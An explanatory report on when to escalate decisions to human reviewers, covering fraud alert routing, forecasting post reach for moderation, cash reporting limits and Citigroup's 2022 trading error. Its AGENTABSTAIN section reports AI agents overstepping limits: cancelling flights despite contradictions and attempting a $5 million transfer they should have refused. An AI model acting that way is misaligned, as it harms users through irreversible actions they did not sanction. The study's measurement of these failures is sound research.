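Earlier work on fraud alerts mainly tested who should review a case. Alves and colleagues used a million synthetic bank account applications. These were modelled on real ones, and 1.1% were fraudulent. A screening model raised alerts, and a method called DeCCaF assigned each alert to one of nine simulated analysts or to a second model. The analysts and the second model handled roughly equal shares.

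In one of six scenarios, rejecting a genuine customer was counted as 5.7% as harmful as missing a fraud. Average harm per 100 alerts was equivalent to 4.58 missed frauds when the model decided every alert, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 with an earlier method and 3.4 with DeCCaF. In another scenario, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

The experiment gave missed frauds and false alarms different costs, but every missed fraud cost the same. It also included no rule that chose cases by model uncertainty alone or by stakes alone. The results are good evidence that matching cases to reviewers can reduce losses under a workload limit, but they don't show which cases to review.

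Newer work also accounts for waiting time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns when to consult experts whose answers arrive late, while cases wait in a queue. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, where a bank can't reverse a completed transfer. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, the transfer goes through if nobody has decided by the end of the hold.

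With six analysts, victims lost 12.1% of their money under a fixed rule that blocked the most suspicious transfers and sent the next most suspicious to an analyst. They lost 22.1% under a rule that sent analysts fewer transfers as the queue grew, and 78.5% with no intervention. With only three analysts, 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expired before anyone reviewed them, and losses under the two rules were no longer distinguishable.

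Scheduling also mattered. Spreading the same analyst hours evenly over the day, instead of matching them to payment volume, raised the share of the fixed rule's alerts that expired from 2% to 52%. These tests show that the best rule for one team may not be the best for a smaller one. They don't show how much using the transfer amounts would have helped, because Zeimarani and colleagues ranked transfers by a fraud score in all of them.

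### Evidence from a live system

None of these experiments randomly assigned live cases to competing rules and compared the losses. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to investigate. The system combines an order's price with its chance of being fraudulent, but the researchers reject simply multiplying the two and investigating every order above a fixed threshold, because that would send almost every expensive order to an investigator and delay many genuine customers.

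They instead compare the expected profit from accepting an order with that from investigating it. Let *v* be the price, *m* the profit margin, *d* the share of the price lost to a fraud, *c* the cost of an investigation and *f* the cost of annoying a genuine customer. Amazon should accept the order if its chance of fraud is below

(*c* + *f* + *m* × *v*) / ((*m* + *d*) × *v* + *f*).

For example, suppose an investigation costs $5, annoying a customer costs $10, the margin is 10% and a fraud loses 90% of the price. The threshold is about 23% for a $100 order and 11% for a $1,000 order, and it never falls below 10%. This floor exists for the same reason as in Elkan's card example. The formula counts every investigated genuine order as a lost sale. If most genuine orders still go through after investigation, the threshold for expensive orders should be lower.

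A chart from Butler and colleagues shows lower fraud losses with the system than without it. But the comparison tests how the system updates the weight given to different fraud signals, so it doesn't show that using price reduced the losses. Amazon's experience shows that a large company can run such a rule, but not how much better it is than using uncertainty or stakes alone.

### When combining the signals pays

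The gain from combining the signals depends on how much each one varies. Suppose that the chance of error and the loss from an error are independent and that each follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If perfect reviewers check the top-ranked 5% of cases, they prevent a share Φ(*s* − 1.645) of the total expected loss, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of whatever the operator ranks by. For the product of the two signals, *s* is the square root of the sum of the squares of the values of *s* for chance of error and for loss.

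In the table, *s* is 1 for the chance of error, so about two thirds of the error chances lie within a factor of 2.7 of the median. Each row gives the corresponding factor for losses.

| Spread of losses | Loss prevented, by doubt | By stakes | By the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 1.3 | 26% | 8% | 27% |
| Within a factor of 2.7 | 26% | 26% | 41% |
| Within a factor of 7.4 | 26% | 64% | 72% |
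| Within a factor of 20 | 26% | 91% | 94% |

Escalating decisions by the product of their stakes and their chance of error has the largest advantage over using either signal alone when the two vary about equally. When the possible losses are nearly equal, the product is hardly better than model uncertainty alone. When losses vary far more than the chances of error, it is hardly better than stakes alone, which may be the better choice because it is simpler and doesn't rely on the model's confidence.

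The table also assumes accurate probabilities. In the third row, escalating by the product is no better than escalating by stakes if random errors put about a third of the estimates off by more than a factor of three, and it is worse if the errors are larger. Recalibration can restore the product's advantage by moving extreme estimates toward the average, as long as the estimates still contain some information about which cases are wrong.

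Operators can't assume that a language model meets this condition. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested models on recorded human decisions in five areas, including loan approval and content moderation. The models' estimates of their own accuracy were wrong in different ways, and the models escalated at different levels of uncertainty. Neither a model's size nor its architecture predicted the level at which it escalated.

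## Whether the stakes can be forecast before a case is routed

Most of the comparisons so far rely on knowing the possible loss, which is reasonable for payments. In other work the operator has to predict the stakes. A social media platform ranks a post for review before anyone knows how many people will see it, an insurer may route a claim years before it learns the final cost, and a hospital has to estimate which patients will get worse. When an AI agent is about to delete a folder, the operator may not know whether another copy exists.

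### What a wrong forecast does to the queue

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims, of which ten will end up costing €1 million each and the other 990 will cost €10,000 each. A forecasting model flags eight of the large claims, but also flags about 20 of the small ones. It classifies about 978 of the 1,000 claims correctly, yet 20 of the 28 claims at the top of the review queue are small. Reviewers with time for ten claims would reach about three large ones. The two large claims that the model missed are far down the queue, and together they cost as much as 200 small claims.

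The highest forecasts include many overestimates because ordinary cases far outnumber large ones, so there are more chances for an ordinary case to be forecast too high. In the example, the claims forecast at €1 million will cost about €290,000 on average. The insurer can correct for this by replacing each forecast with the average final cost of past claims that had the same forecast. The correction doesn't change the order if the insurer ranks claims by stakes alone, but it can if the insurer ranks them by expected loss. Suppose one claim is forecast at €1 million with a 1% chance of error, and another is known to cost €100,000 with a 5% chance of error. The first claim initially ranks higher, with an expected loss of €10,000 against €5,000, but the correction reduces its expected loss to €2,900 and moves it below the second.

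A stakes forecast is harder to correct when it goes wrong in the same cases as the decision. Suppose someone posts a threat in slang that a platform's software doesn't recognize. The software gives the post a low probability of breaking the rules and, for the same reason, a low estimate of possible harm. If both estimates are a tenth of what they should be, the expected loss comes out at a hundredth of its true value, and the post moves down the review queue. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah et al., 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built for its review queues, and notes that nobody knows the severity of a post until someone has reviewed it. View counts don't have this weakness, since a platform can count views without interpreting the post.

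### Forecasting reach before anyone has seen a post

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how often people would retweet a post, using only information available before it was posted. Their data covered 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites. Fewer than 3% of these tweets were retweeted by ten or more users.

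Content features, including the topic, the website and the past success of the same link, together explained less than 5% of the variation in retweets. Basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers, explained almost 20%. Adding the author's average number of retweets on earlier posts raised this to 42%, or 48% for tweets with complete information, and further details hardly helped. A forecast of this kind will rank famous accounts highly and tend to miss the rare post from an unknown account that spreads widely.

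Martin and colleagues suspect that much of the rest is chance. In a simulated network, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of each post's appeal could sometimes do much better, but small errors in that knowledge sharply reduced the best achievable accuracy. They also discuss an earlier model by Bakshy and colleagues, which explained only about a third of the variation between individual tweets, although its average predictions matched average outcomes almost exactly. An expected-loss rule can still use such forecasts, because it needs the right average for each group of similar cases. It will prevent less harm than it would if the outcomes were known.

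In the earlier lognormal example, imperfect forecasts reduce the share of the loss prevented from Φ(*s* − 1.645) to Φ(*R* × *s* − 1.645), where *R*² is the share of the variation in the logarithm of the loss that the forecasts explain. This assumes that every decision is equally likely to be wrong and that reviewers check the 5% of cases with the highest forecasts. The column headings give the spread of losses, as in the earlier table.

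| Variation that the forecast explains | Loss prevented, spread within a factor of 7.4 | Loss prevented, spread within a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 17% |
| 20% | 23% | 38% |
| 48% | 40% | 67% |
| 100% | 64% | 91% |

Checking a random 5% of cases would prevent 5% of the loss, so even the weakest forecast lets reviewers prevent more than twice as much. The match with Twitter is only rough, because retweet counts don't follow this distribution exactly. But the table suggests that a forecast that leaves half the variation unexplained can still give well over half the benefit of a perfect one.

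### Forecasting reach from early growth

Forecasts improve once a post has begun to spread. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied 150,572 photos posted publicly on Facebook and reshared at least five times. Their model predicted whether each photo would reach ten reshares. About half did, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time, while the model was right 79.5% of the time. A version that used only the timing of the first five reshares was right 78.0% of the time, compared with 55.8% for one that used only the content.

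The model predicted the next doubling more accurately for photos with 25 reshares than for photos with five, but a doubling is small compared with the range of possible outcomes. If every post had an even chance of doubling at every size, about one in 1,000 would double ten times and grow a thousandfold. These posts matter most to a stakes rule. However, Cheng and colleagues found that, from the same early portion of their spread, it was significantly harder to predict which photos would grow large among those with 1,000 to 2,000 reshares than among those with 100 to 200. Separate postings of the same photo also reached very different sizes.

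Researchers at Meta and the London School of Economics designed a model that forecasts the number of views itself, partly so that moderators could see the most important posts first. Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues (2022), in *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons*, treat views as events that trigger further views, for example when a viewer reshares the post. Let *λ* be the number of views per hour that the post is getting now, *μ* the average number of further views that each view directly triggers, and *β* the rate at which a view's influence fades. The expected number of views in the next *h* hours is

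(*λ* / *α*) × (1 − e^(−*αh*)), where *α* = *β* × (1 − *μ*).

Suppose a post is getting 1,000 views an hour, *β* is 0.5 and each view triggers 0.8 more (*μ* = 0.8). Then *α* is 0.1, and the post should get 10,000 more views in total, about 6,300 of them in the next ten hours. If each view triggers 0.9 more instead, the total doubles to 20,000. In this model *μ* must be below 1, because otherwise the expected total would have no limit. The closer *μ* is to 1, the more a small error in it changes the forecast.

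Fitting these quantities to each post's full history would take too much computing for a platform of Facebook's size. Haimovich and colleagues instead train one predictor for the views over a fixed period, such as the next day, and another for *α*. The formula then uses *α* to convert the predicted views to any other period. If the first predictor gives 9,000 views in 24 hours and *α* is 0.1, the forecast for the next six hours is about 4,500. The predictors use 1,889 measurements. The post's views so far account for 53% of the importance in the first predictor and the properties of its content for 1%, which agrees with the findings on Twitter and Facebook photos.

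Forecasts of eventual views were tested on 100,000 posts from public pages, such as those of companies and celebrities. The middle column gives the median error as a share of the true number of views. The last column gives Kendall's τ, which measures how well the forecast order matches the true order (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance).

| Posts | Median error | Rank agreement (τ) |
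|---|---|---|
| All | 56.5% | 0.821 |
| Less than 24 hours old | 45.1% | 0.824 |
| More than 24 hours old | 57.3% | 0.821 |
| Fewer than 1,000 views | 65.1% | 0.713 |
| More than 1,000 views | 55.2% | 0.796 |

Half the forecasts were therefore wrong by more than 56.5%, which is tolerable in a queue where one post may get a thousand times as many views as another. A τ of 0.821 means that the model put about 91% of pairs of posts in the right order. The model was again weakest on the posts with the most views. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 2 million views.

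Forecasts for posts less than a day old had a smaller percentage error than those for older posts. This suggests that a platform can get a useful ranking on the first day, when most of the views are still to come. The two groups contain different posts, so the difference doesn't mean that the forecast for a given post gets worse with time.

The test may overstate how well the model would work for moderation. Moderators had reviewed all these posts and found that none broke the rules, and harmful posts may spread differently. Posts from pages are also easier to predict. Cheng and colleagues were right about more than 80% of photos from pages, but slightly under 70% of those from individual users. Haimovich and colleagues show a post whose views came in several bursts, some of them days after it appeared. In the formula, expected views decline steadily from the present, so it can't predict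 a burst, although the forecast rises once one has begun.

Recent work still has these limits. *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026) predicts the shape of a post's growth on X but leaves predicting its final size to future research. Its fitted values apply only to November 2025 through January 2026, because any change to X's recommendation algorithm may alter how posts spread. *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (2025) cautions that its findings on memes may not extend to news or long discussions. Operators who rely on forecasts of reach therefore have to keep checking them against actual reach.

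### How Meta ranks posts for review

In August 2020, Facebook announced a ranking by severity, virality and likelihood of violation, which replaced a chronological queue of user reports. The ranking also covered posts that Facebook's own systems had found, and the company expected reviewers to spend more time on users' appeals and on checking the automated systems. Meta listed the same three factors in a description last updated in November 2024, but gave no weights.

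Makhijani and colleagues give an example of a formula for ranking viral posts for monitoring. It estimates the chances that a post is about civic matters, about health and about COVID, and multiplies the highest of the three by a weight *w*. It then multiplies the post's predicted views by the result, or by 1 if the result is less than 1. With a weight of 4, a post with 10,000 predicted views and a 90% chance of being about health scores 36,000, and ranks ahead of a dance video with 30,000 predicted views. Topic is a rough substitute for severity, which is unknown when the posts are ranked. In a simulation, a weight of 4 achieved at least half of the possible increase in reviews of widely seen posts on these topics, with only a modest loss of overall coverage. Unlike the ranking that Facebook announced, this formula does not include how likely a post is to break the rules.

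Makhijani and colleagues tested a score for ranking reports that need a quick answer. The score takes the estimated chance that a case will need escalating and adds a term that grows with waiting time, so that low-ranked cases don't wait forever. Weighting waiting time more heavily reduced missed deadlines but made urgent cases wait longer.

### Scoring again as views grow

A platform can also wait until a video has drawn many views before escalating it, which requires no forecast. TikTok says its automated systems may send videos with a high number of views to moderators for another check against its rules. A video can't reach millions of views without first passing the lower threshold for this check, so the most viewed videos aren't missed. The drawback is that many people have already seen the video by the time it reaches the threshold.

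The right limit depends on how many reviews the platform can carry out. If half of all videos that reach any given size go on to double, lowering the limit from 10,000 views to 5,000 halves the views before review but doubles the number of videos to check. A video gaining 1,000 views an hour will collect another 6,000 if the review takes six hours, so fast-growing videos should enter the queue earlier. This requires a forecast for only the next few hours, which is easier than predicting a final total. Gocmen and colleagues tested a compromise of this kind on YouTube videos, using a score that combines recent views with a capped forecast.

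When Cheng and colleagues compared photos that had all reached at least 100 reshares, their predictions of which would grow largest improved steadily with each reshare they observed, so there is no natural point at which to stop waiting and make the prediction. But the longer they waited, the more people had already seen the photo.

### What late removal cost around the Capitol riot

Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, studied Facebook posts from 2,551 American news sources. The posts dated from 14 December 2020 to 15 January 2021, a period that includes the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. The researchers compared daily records and identified 10,811 posts that had disappeared. They used surviving posts from the same page to estimate how many reactions, shares and comments each missing post would have received.

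Half of the posts removed before 4 January had been up for at least 21 hours. Posts typically received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours, so most of the audience had already responded by the time these posts were removed.

| Posts removed | Share of predicted engagement prevented |
|---|---|
| Before 4 January | 21.2% |
| 4 to 11 January | 25.8% |
| From 12 January | 14.9% |
| From 12 January, more than 30 hours after posting | 0.60% |

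Over the whole period, removals prevented at most 21.3% of the predicted engagement. Facebook announced a stricter policy on 11 January and appears to have applied it to old posts, so a slow queue does not explain the low figures from 12 January. Better forecasts of reach would not have helped with posts that broke no rules when they spread.

Under a stakes rule, viral posts (those with at least 14,600 reactions, shares and comments) should have come first. Before 4 January, only 61 of the 3,843 removed posts were viral, but they had received 45% of the engagement. Their median time to removal was 24 hours, three hours longer than for all removed posts. Removing a viral post prevented an average of 7,289 reactions, shares and comments, compared with 151 for other removed posts.

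The steady decline in Haimovich and colleagues' formula roughly fits these results. If the remaining engagement halves every nine and a half hours, 22% is left after 21 hours and 11% after 30. On that curve, removing a post after ten hours would prevent 48% of its engagement, and removing it after two hours would prevent 86%, four times as much as after 21 hours. A ranking made at two hours could therefore do as well as one made at 21 hours, even if the harmful posts it brought to reviewers had only a quarter of the potential audience. This is a strong reason to act on a rough forecast instead of waiting for a good one. Goldstein and colleagues also suggest that Facebook could recommend new posts more slowly, or have people review the few posts likely to go viral before they spread. Slower recommendation would give reviewers more time without requiring better predictions.

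The figures leave out posts that Facebook blocked before publication, and probably many that it removed within hours, since the records were daily. They also include some posts that publishers deleted themselves. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, for example, takes down appeals once it has found a child. But the rate of removals changed sharply at 30 hours across many pages, which suggests that Facebook made most of the removals.

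### Whether AI agents recognise a grave action

An agent's operator could ask the agent to judge the stakes. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice when they should refuse or ask before acting, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one version of each task, the agent should go ahead. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a disproportionate risk, makes it wrong to go ahead. A model scores on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

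An agent can see the danger in the "high stakes" tasks from the request or the available tools, but in the "emergent risk" tasks it can discover the danger only while working.

| Model | All tasks | High stakes | Emergent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 53.3% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 48.1% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 48.8% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 43.3% | 60.7% |
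| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.7% | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 40.2% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 44.8% | 54.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46.2% | 29.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.9% | 48.1% | 51.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.9% | 22.7% | 42.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.4% | 29.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.6% | 32.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7% | 24.0% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 6.7% | 45.8% |
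| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4% | 32.3% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 26.1% | 42.8% |

The models averaged 36% on the high-stakes pairs and 55% on the emergent risks. They were worse at recognising a grave action in advance, which is when the decision to escalate has to be made. A low score can also mean that a model failed the safe version. But DeepSeek V4 Pro held back from the dangerous version in only 10% of the high-stakes pairs where it completed the safe one, compared with 77.5% for Opus 4.7.

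Agents were also no more careful when a task would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In the versions where they should have held back, they refused or asked in 63% of these tasks, compared with 62% of tasks that only required a report. This comparison groups minor changes with irreversible ones, so it doesn't show whether agents can tell them apart. Other cases suggest that they often can't, or that they notice too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Three models attempted a $5 million transfer that they should have refused, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

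Each model attempted each task once, and each kind of risk had only 30 to 39 pairs, so small differences between models mean little. The test did not include newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5. Later Claude and Gemini models held back more reliably than earlier ones, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at completing tasks and worse at holding back.

An operator who lets such an agent estimate the stakes risks the correlated errors described earlier. In tasks where the warning appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received it in a tool's output. An agent that overlooks the warning will probably rate the action as both correct and harmless. It is safer to attach the stakes to the tools, as OpenAI's approval rule for writes does. Liu and colleagues did this for their own scoring, labelling each of their 541 tools by whether it looks up,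 checks or changes something. A label doesn't show whether another flight is available, so the operator also needs to make the agent check that before the tool will cancel the first one.

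## What fixed amount limits do in banking, payments and trading

A bank knows the size of a payment before deciding how to handle it, so it can apply a fixed limit. Any payment above the limit gets different treatment, however confident the software is. Many limits only delay the payment, prompt the person making it to confirm it or trigger a report, without involving a second person.

### What happens above a limit

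Companies often let employees approve payments up to an amount that depends on their rank. For example, a clerk might approve up to €5,000, a department head up to €50,000 and the finance director anything larger. For large payments, many firms also require two-person release. One employee enters the payee, the account number and the amount, and the software holds the payment until a colleague releases it from a different login. This stops one careless or dishonest employee from sending the money alone. The colleague is supposed to compare the payment with the invoice before releasing it, and the rule prevents mistakes only if they do.

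| Control | What happens above the limit | Who decides next |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by rank | The payment waits for someone senior enough | Another person |
| Two-person release | The payment waits for a colleague | Another person |
| Suspension | A trade stops until a separate desk releases it | Another person |
| Warning | A message appears, which the user can dismiss | The same user |
| Extra authentication | The payer has to prove their identity again | The same payer |
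| Delay | The payment goes through later unless the customer cancels it | The same customer |
| Hard block | The payment or trade does not go ahead | Nobody |
| Report | The payment goes ahead and the bank files a record | Nobody, unless an investigator later opens the record |

Only approval by rank, two-person release and suspension always escalate a case. A hard block can also lead to escalation if a manager can lift it for a genuine payment. Extra authentication can stop a thief who has stolen a password, but it does little to protect a customer whom a scammer has persuaded to pay.

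Banks usually combine several of these controls. In 2022, Singapore's central bank and banking association announced a default limit of S$5,000 on online transfers, and extra customer confirmations for transactions of any amount that banks' fraud surveillance flags as high-risk (Monetary Authority of Singapore and Association of Banks in Singapore, *Additional Measures to Strengthen the Security of Digital Banking*, 2022).

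### What a fixed limit assumes

A fixed limit is the expected-loss rule with the same chance of error, *p*, for every payment. If a review costs *c* and corrects a share *r* of the errors, the firm should review every payment above

*L* = *c* / (*r* × *p*).

If a review costs $8 and corrects 90% of errors, a $10,000 limit is right when about one payment in 1,125 is wrong. Under that limit, reviewers waste time on large payments that are less likely than this to be wrong, while smaller payments that are much more likely to be wrong go unreviewed.

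By the same formula, a limit should rise with inflation. If wages and prices rise sevenfold, a review costs seven times as much, so the right limit is seven times as high. Keeping the old limit would make sense only if payments had also become seven times as likely to be wrong.

### Half a century of cash reports above $10,000

US banks, casinos and other financial institutions must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, a limit the Treasury set in 1972. Each report gives the person's name, address and taxpayer number, and goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. FinCEN officials said that nobody had recorded why the Treasury chose $10,000, and that the amount may come from a 1945 wartime rule. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, gives this history.

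The Treasury has never adjusted the limit for inflation, and annual filings rose from 12.9 million in 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. If the limit had kept pace with prices, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every fiscal year from 2014. Doubling the limit to $20,000 would have cut the 2023 total by 65%.

Institutions filed about 167 million reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. Agencies had the most time to access the 2014 reports, but had accessed only 7.6% of them by the end of 2023. These figures exclude access through several large agencies' internal systems. Counting both the portal and those systems, GAO found that agencies accessed fewer than 3% of the decade's reports in 2023.

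Access is an imperfect measure of use. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or read the main details on a search page without the portal recording anything.

FinCEN estimated that a report takes about eight minutes to file, or about 2.8 million hours for the 2023 reports. From FinCEN's figures, GAO calculated an average cost of about $3.40 per report. Several banks and credit unions put the cost between $10 and $81, largely because staff review the forms before filing. Since 5.4% of reports were accessed through the portal, the filing cost per report accessed there is about $63 using GAO's figure and roughly $185 to $1,500 using the banks' and credit unions' figures.

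The amount of cash was also a fairly weak guide to which reports agencies wanted. The table shows the share of reports that agencies other than the FBI accessed in fiscal 2023. The rows for types of institution cover reports filed from 2019, and the other rows cover reports filed from 2014.

| Reports | Share accessed in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Above $50,000 | 3.4% |
| Below $50,000 | 2.2% |
| From money services businesses, such as money transmitters | 9.8% |
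| From casinos | 4.3% |
| From banks and other deposit-takers | 2.7% |
| Involving restaurants and bars | 1.6% |
| Involving petrol stations | 1.5% |

Reports from money services businesses were more than three times as likely to be of interest as those from banks, a larger difference than between reports of high and low amounts. A rule that also depended on who filed the report, or what kind of business handled the cash, could therefore remove many unwanted reports without changing the limit.

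### Law enforcement's case for keeping the reports

Investigators treat the reports as a database to search once they have a suspect. A bank may file a report before anyone has reason to look at the person it names, so a low access rate is partly to be expected. A report can also name the person who carried the cash into the bank for a business, which ordinary bank records may not do.

GAO surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access, and 197 replied. It estimated that 96% had used the reports between January 2021 and January 2024, and that 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. About 76% thought a higher limit would harm their ability to fight crime. Officials also argued that criminals who split cash deposits to stay under $10,000 still expose themselves, because banks must report suspected splitting. Banks filed over 575,000 such reports in fiscal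 2023.

The access figures partly support the agencies. If the limit had followed inflation and removed the smallest 90% of reports, it would also have removed about 85% of the reports agencies accessed, assuming they access 2.2% of the smaller reports and 3.4% of the larger ones. The many unused reports therefore don't show that investigators would lose little under a higher limit.

However, the agencies don't pay for the filing, and few of them track what the reports achieve. The criminal investigation branch of the IRS, the tax authority, does count the cases that began with a cash report, and there are about 35 a year. An estimated 90% of agencies could have used reports of suspicious activity instead of cash reports, and 64% could have done so with similar efficiency. Banks file suspicious activity reports because something looks wrong rather than because of the amount alone, so these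 reports are closer to escalation by the chance of wrongdoing.

### The Treasury's position in late 2026

Congress told the Treasury to review the limit by January 2022, but FinCEN had not finished the review by mid-2024. FinCEN then agreed with GAO's recommendation to reduce the number of unused reports.

In September 2026 the Treasury was still considering a higher limit. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on increases, based partly on how long a bank has known the customer, to reduce the burden on community banks. Considering the length of the relationship would add a rough estimate of the chance of wrongdoing to a rule that has so far used only the amount, but it would work poorly against a business that has laundered money through the same bank for years.

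FinCEN has lowered the cash reporting limit for some businesses near the Mexican border. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions from $1,000. These businesses belong to the group whose reports agencies access most often, so a lower limit there is easier to justify than one for every bank.

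FinCEN also dropped a plan to lower the threshold for keeping records on some transfers across US borders to $250. The threshold remains at $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* of November 2026. The decision did not change the separate limit for cash reports.

### How a $58 million trade became $444 billion

Citigroup's London trading business already had warnings, hard blocks, suspensions and staff monitoring its trades when a trader made a very large mistake on 2 May 2022. Two British regulators described what went wrong, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in its *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority in its own *Final Notice* (2024). The FCA supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises their financial soundness.

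The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. A tool that could have built the basket was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader typed the order directly into the order system. The trader entered 58 million as the quantity instead of the value, so the system created an order for 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,684. The basket contained 349 stocks and was worth $444 billion.

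The trader checked only one field of the result. That field was meant to show the quantity multiplied by the index's previous day's closing price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of them were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings, which the trader could override. The only other option in the box was to cancel everything. The trader overrode the soft warnings without reading the whole list. A final box showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders began reaching the trading algorithm at most 40 seconds after the box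 of warnings appeared.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Basket entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on single stocks | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Passed to the algorithm for sale during the day | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | $163 billion |
| Available for sale without suspension | $24.6 billion |
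| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm sold each order in small pieces over the day, so most of the shares were still unsold when the trader noticed a rapidly growing position at 09:07 and cancelled the basket at 09:10. By then an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen by just over 4%. The mistake cost Citigroup $48 million, and the regulators fined the business a total of £61.6 million for control failures, some of which dated back to 2018.

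### Why the warnings failed and the hard blocks did not stop everything

A warning returns the decision to the person who made the mistake. The trader had just seen a figure that seemed to confirm the order, so had reason to treat the warnings as routine. The trader would have had to go through 40 screens of text to read all 711 of them. The most useful warning came from a soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket, but without market data the message showed only that the system could not find the total value.

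A hard block works even when nobody is paying attention, but it limits only the quantity it measures. Citigroup's blocks applied to each stock separately and stopped any order for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares. The $2 billion limit was 34 times the value of the whole intended basket. The two blocks stopped 58 orders and let the other 291 continue.

Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of the basket. Its New York desk had introduced one in 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA found that the same kind of block in London would have cancelled every order. So would a block that Citigroup already used for orders sent straight to exchanges but not for this basket, which stopped any order for more than 95% of the shares that normally trade in a day. This second limit rises and falls with trading volume.

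Citigroup added both blocks within two weeks and cut the limit for a single stock to $250 million. A $4 billion block still wouldn't stop someone from entering a basket of $580 million instead of $58 million, which would trigger only the $100 million warning. A block low enough to stop such errors would also stop many genuine trades. It would be safer to send baskets between $100 million and $4 billion to a second person who hasn't already decided that they are correct.

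Suspensions are designed to do this, because a separate desk has to release a suspended order. They stopped most of the remaining value on the day, but one of the limits behind them was out of date. Until March 2020, Citigroup suspended trading in a stock after a 5% price move. It then raised the limit to 15% because the pandemic had made markets turbulent, and nobody reviewed the change for two years. The control suspended only eight orders, fewer than it would have at 5%. A limit left unchanged can therefore become too loose, just as the limit for US cash reports became too strict.

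People also failed to act on the alerts they received. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and its replacements did not escalate 284 alerts about orders above $25 million. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the replacement desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

Citigroup had a related problem in 2018, when a monitoring screen listed alerts without ranking them by size. Staff worked through them in order and did not notice that an exchange had rejected a large sale until the exchange's closing auction was over. A matching purchase of two million shares had gone through without the sale, pushing up the price, and the bank lost $2.7 million. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, Citigroup then decided to allow trades without a price limit only if a senior head of a trading desk approved them,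 so approval before the trade replaced an alert to monitoring staff.

### European limits that depend on the fraud rate

EU payment law combines an amount limit with an estimate of fraud risk. Payers normally have to prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a code on their phone. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, a payment provider can skip this step for an online payment that it considers low-risk. The largest payment it can exempt depends on its fraud rate, which is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of the same type.

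| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers | Expected fraud on the largest card payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | €0.05 |

The last column multiplies the amount by the fraud rate for cards. If fraud is equally common in payments of every size, no exempt card payment has an expected fraud loss of more than €0.15. A provider with €400,000 of fraud in €1 billion of card payments has a rate of 0.04%, so it can exempt payments up to €250. If its rate stays above 0.06% for two consecutive quarters, it loses the exemption for payments between €100 and €250 until the rate has been low enough for a quarter. The limit therefore changes with the provider's fraud rate, and providers have a commercial reason to reduce fraud because customers dislike the extra step.

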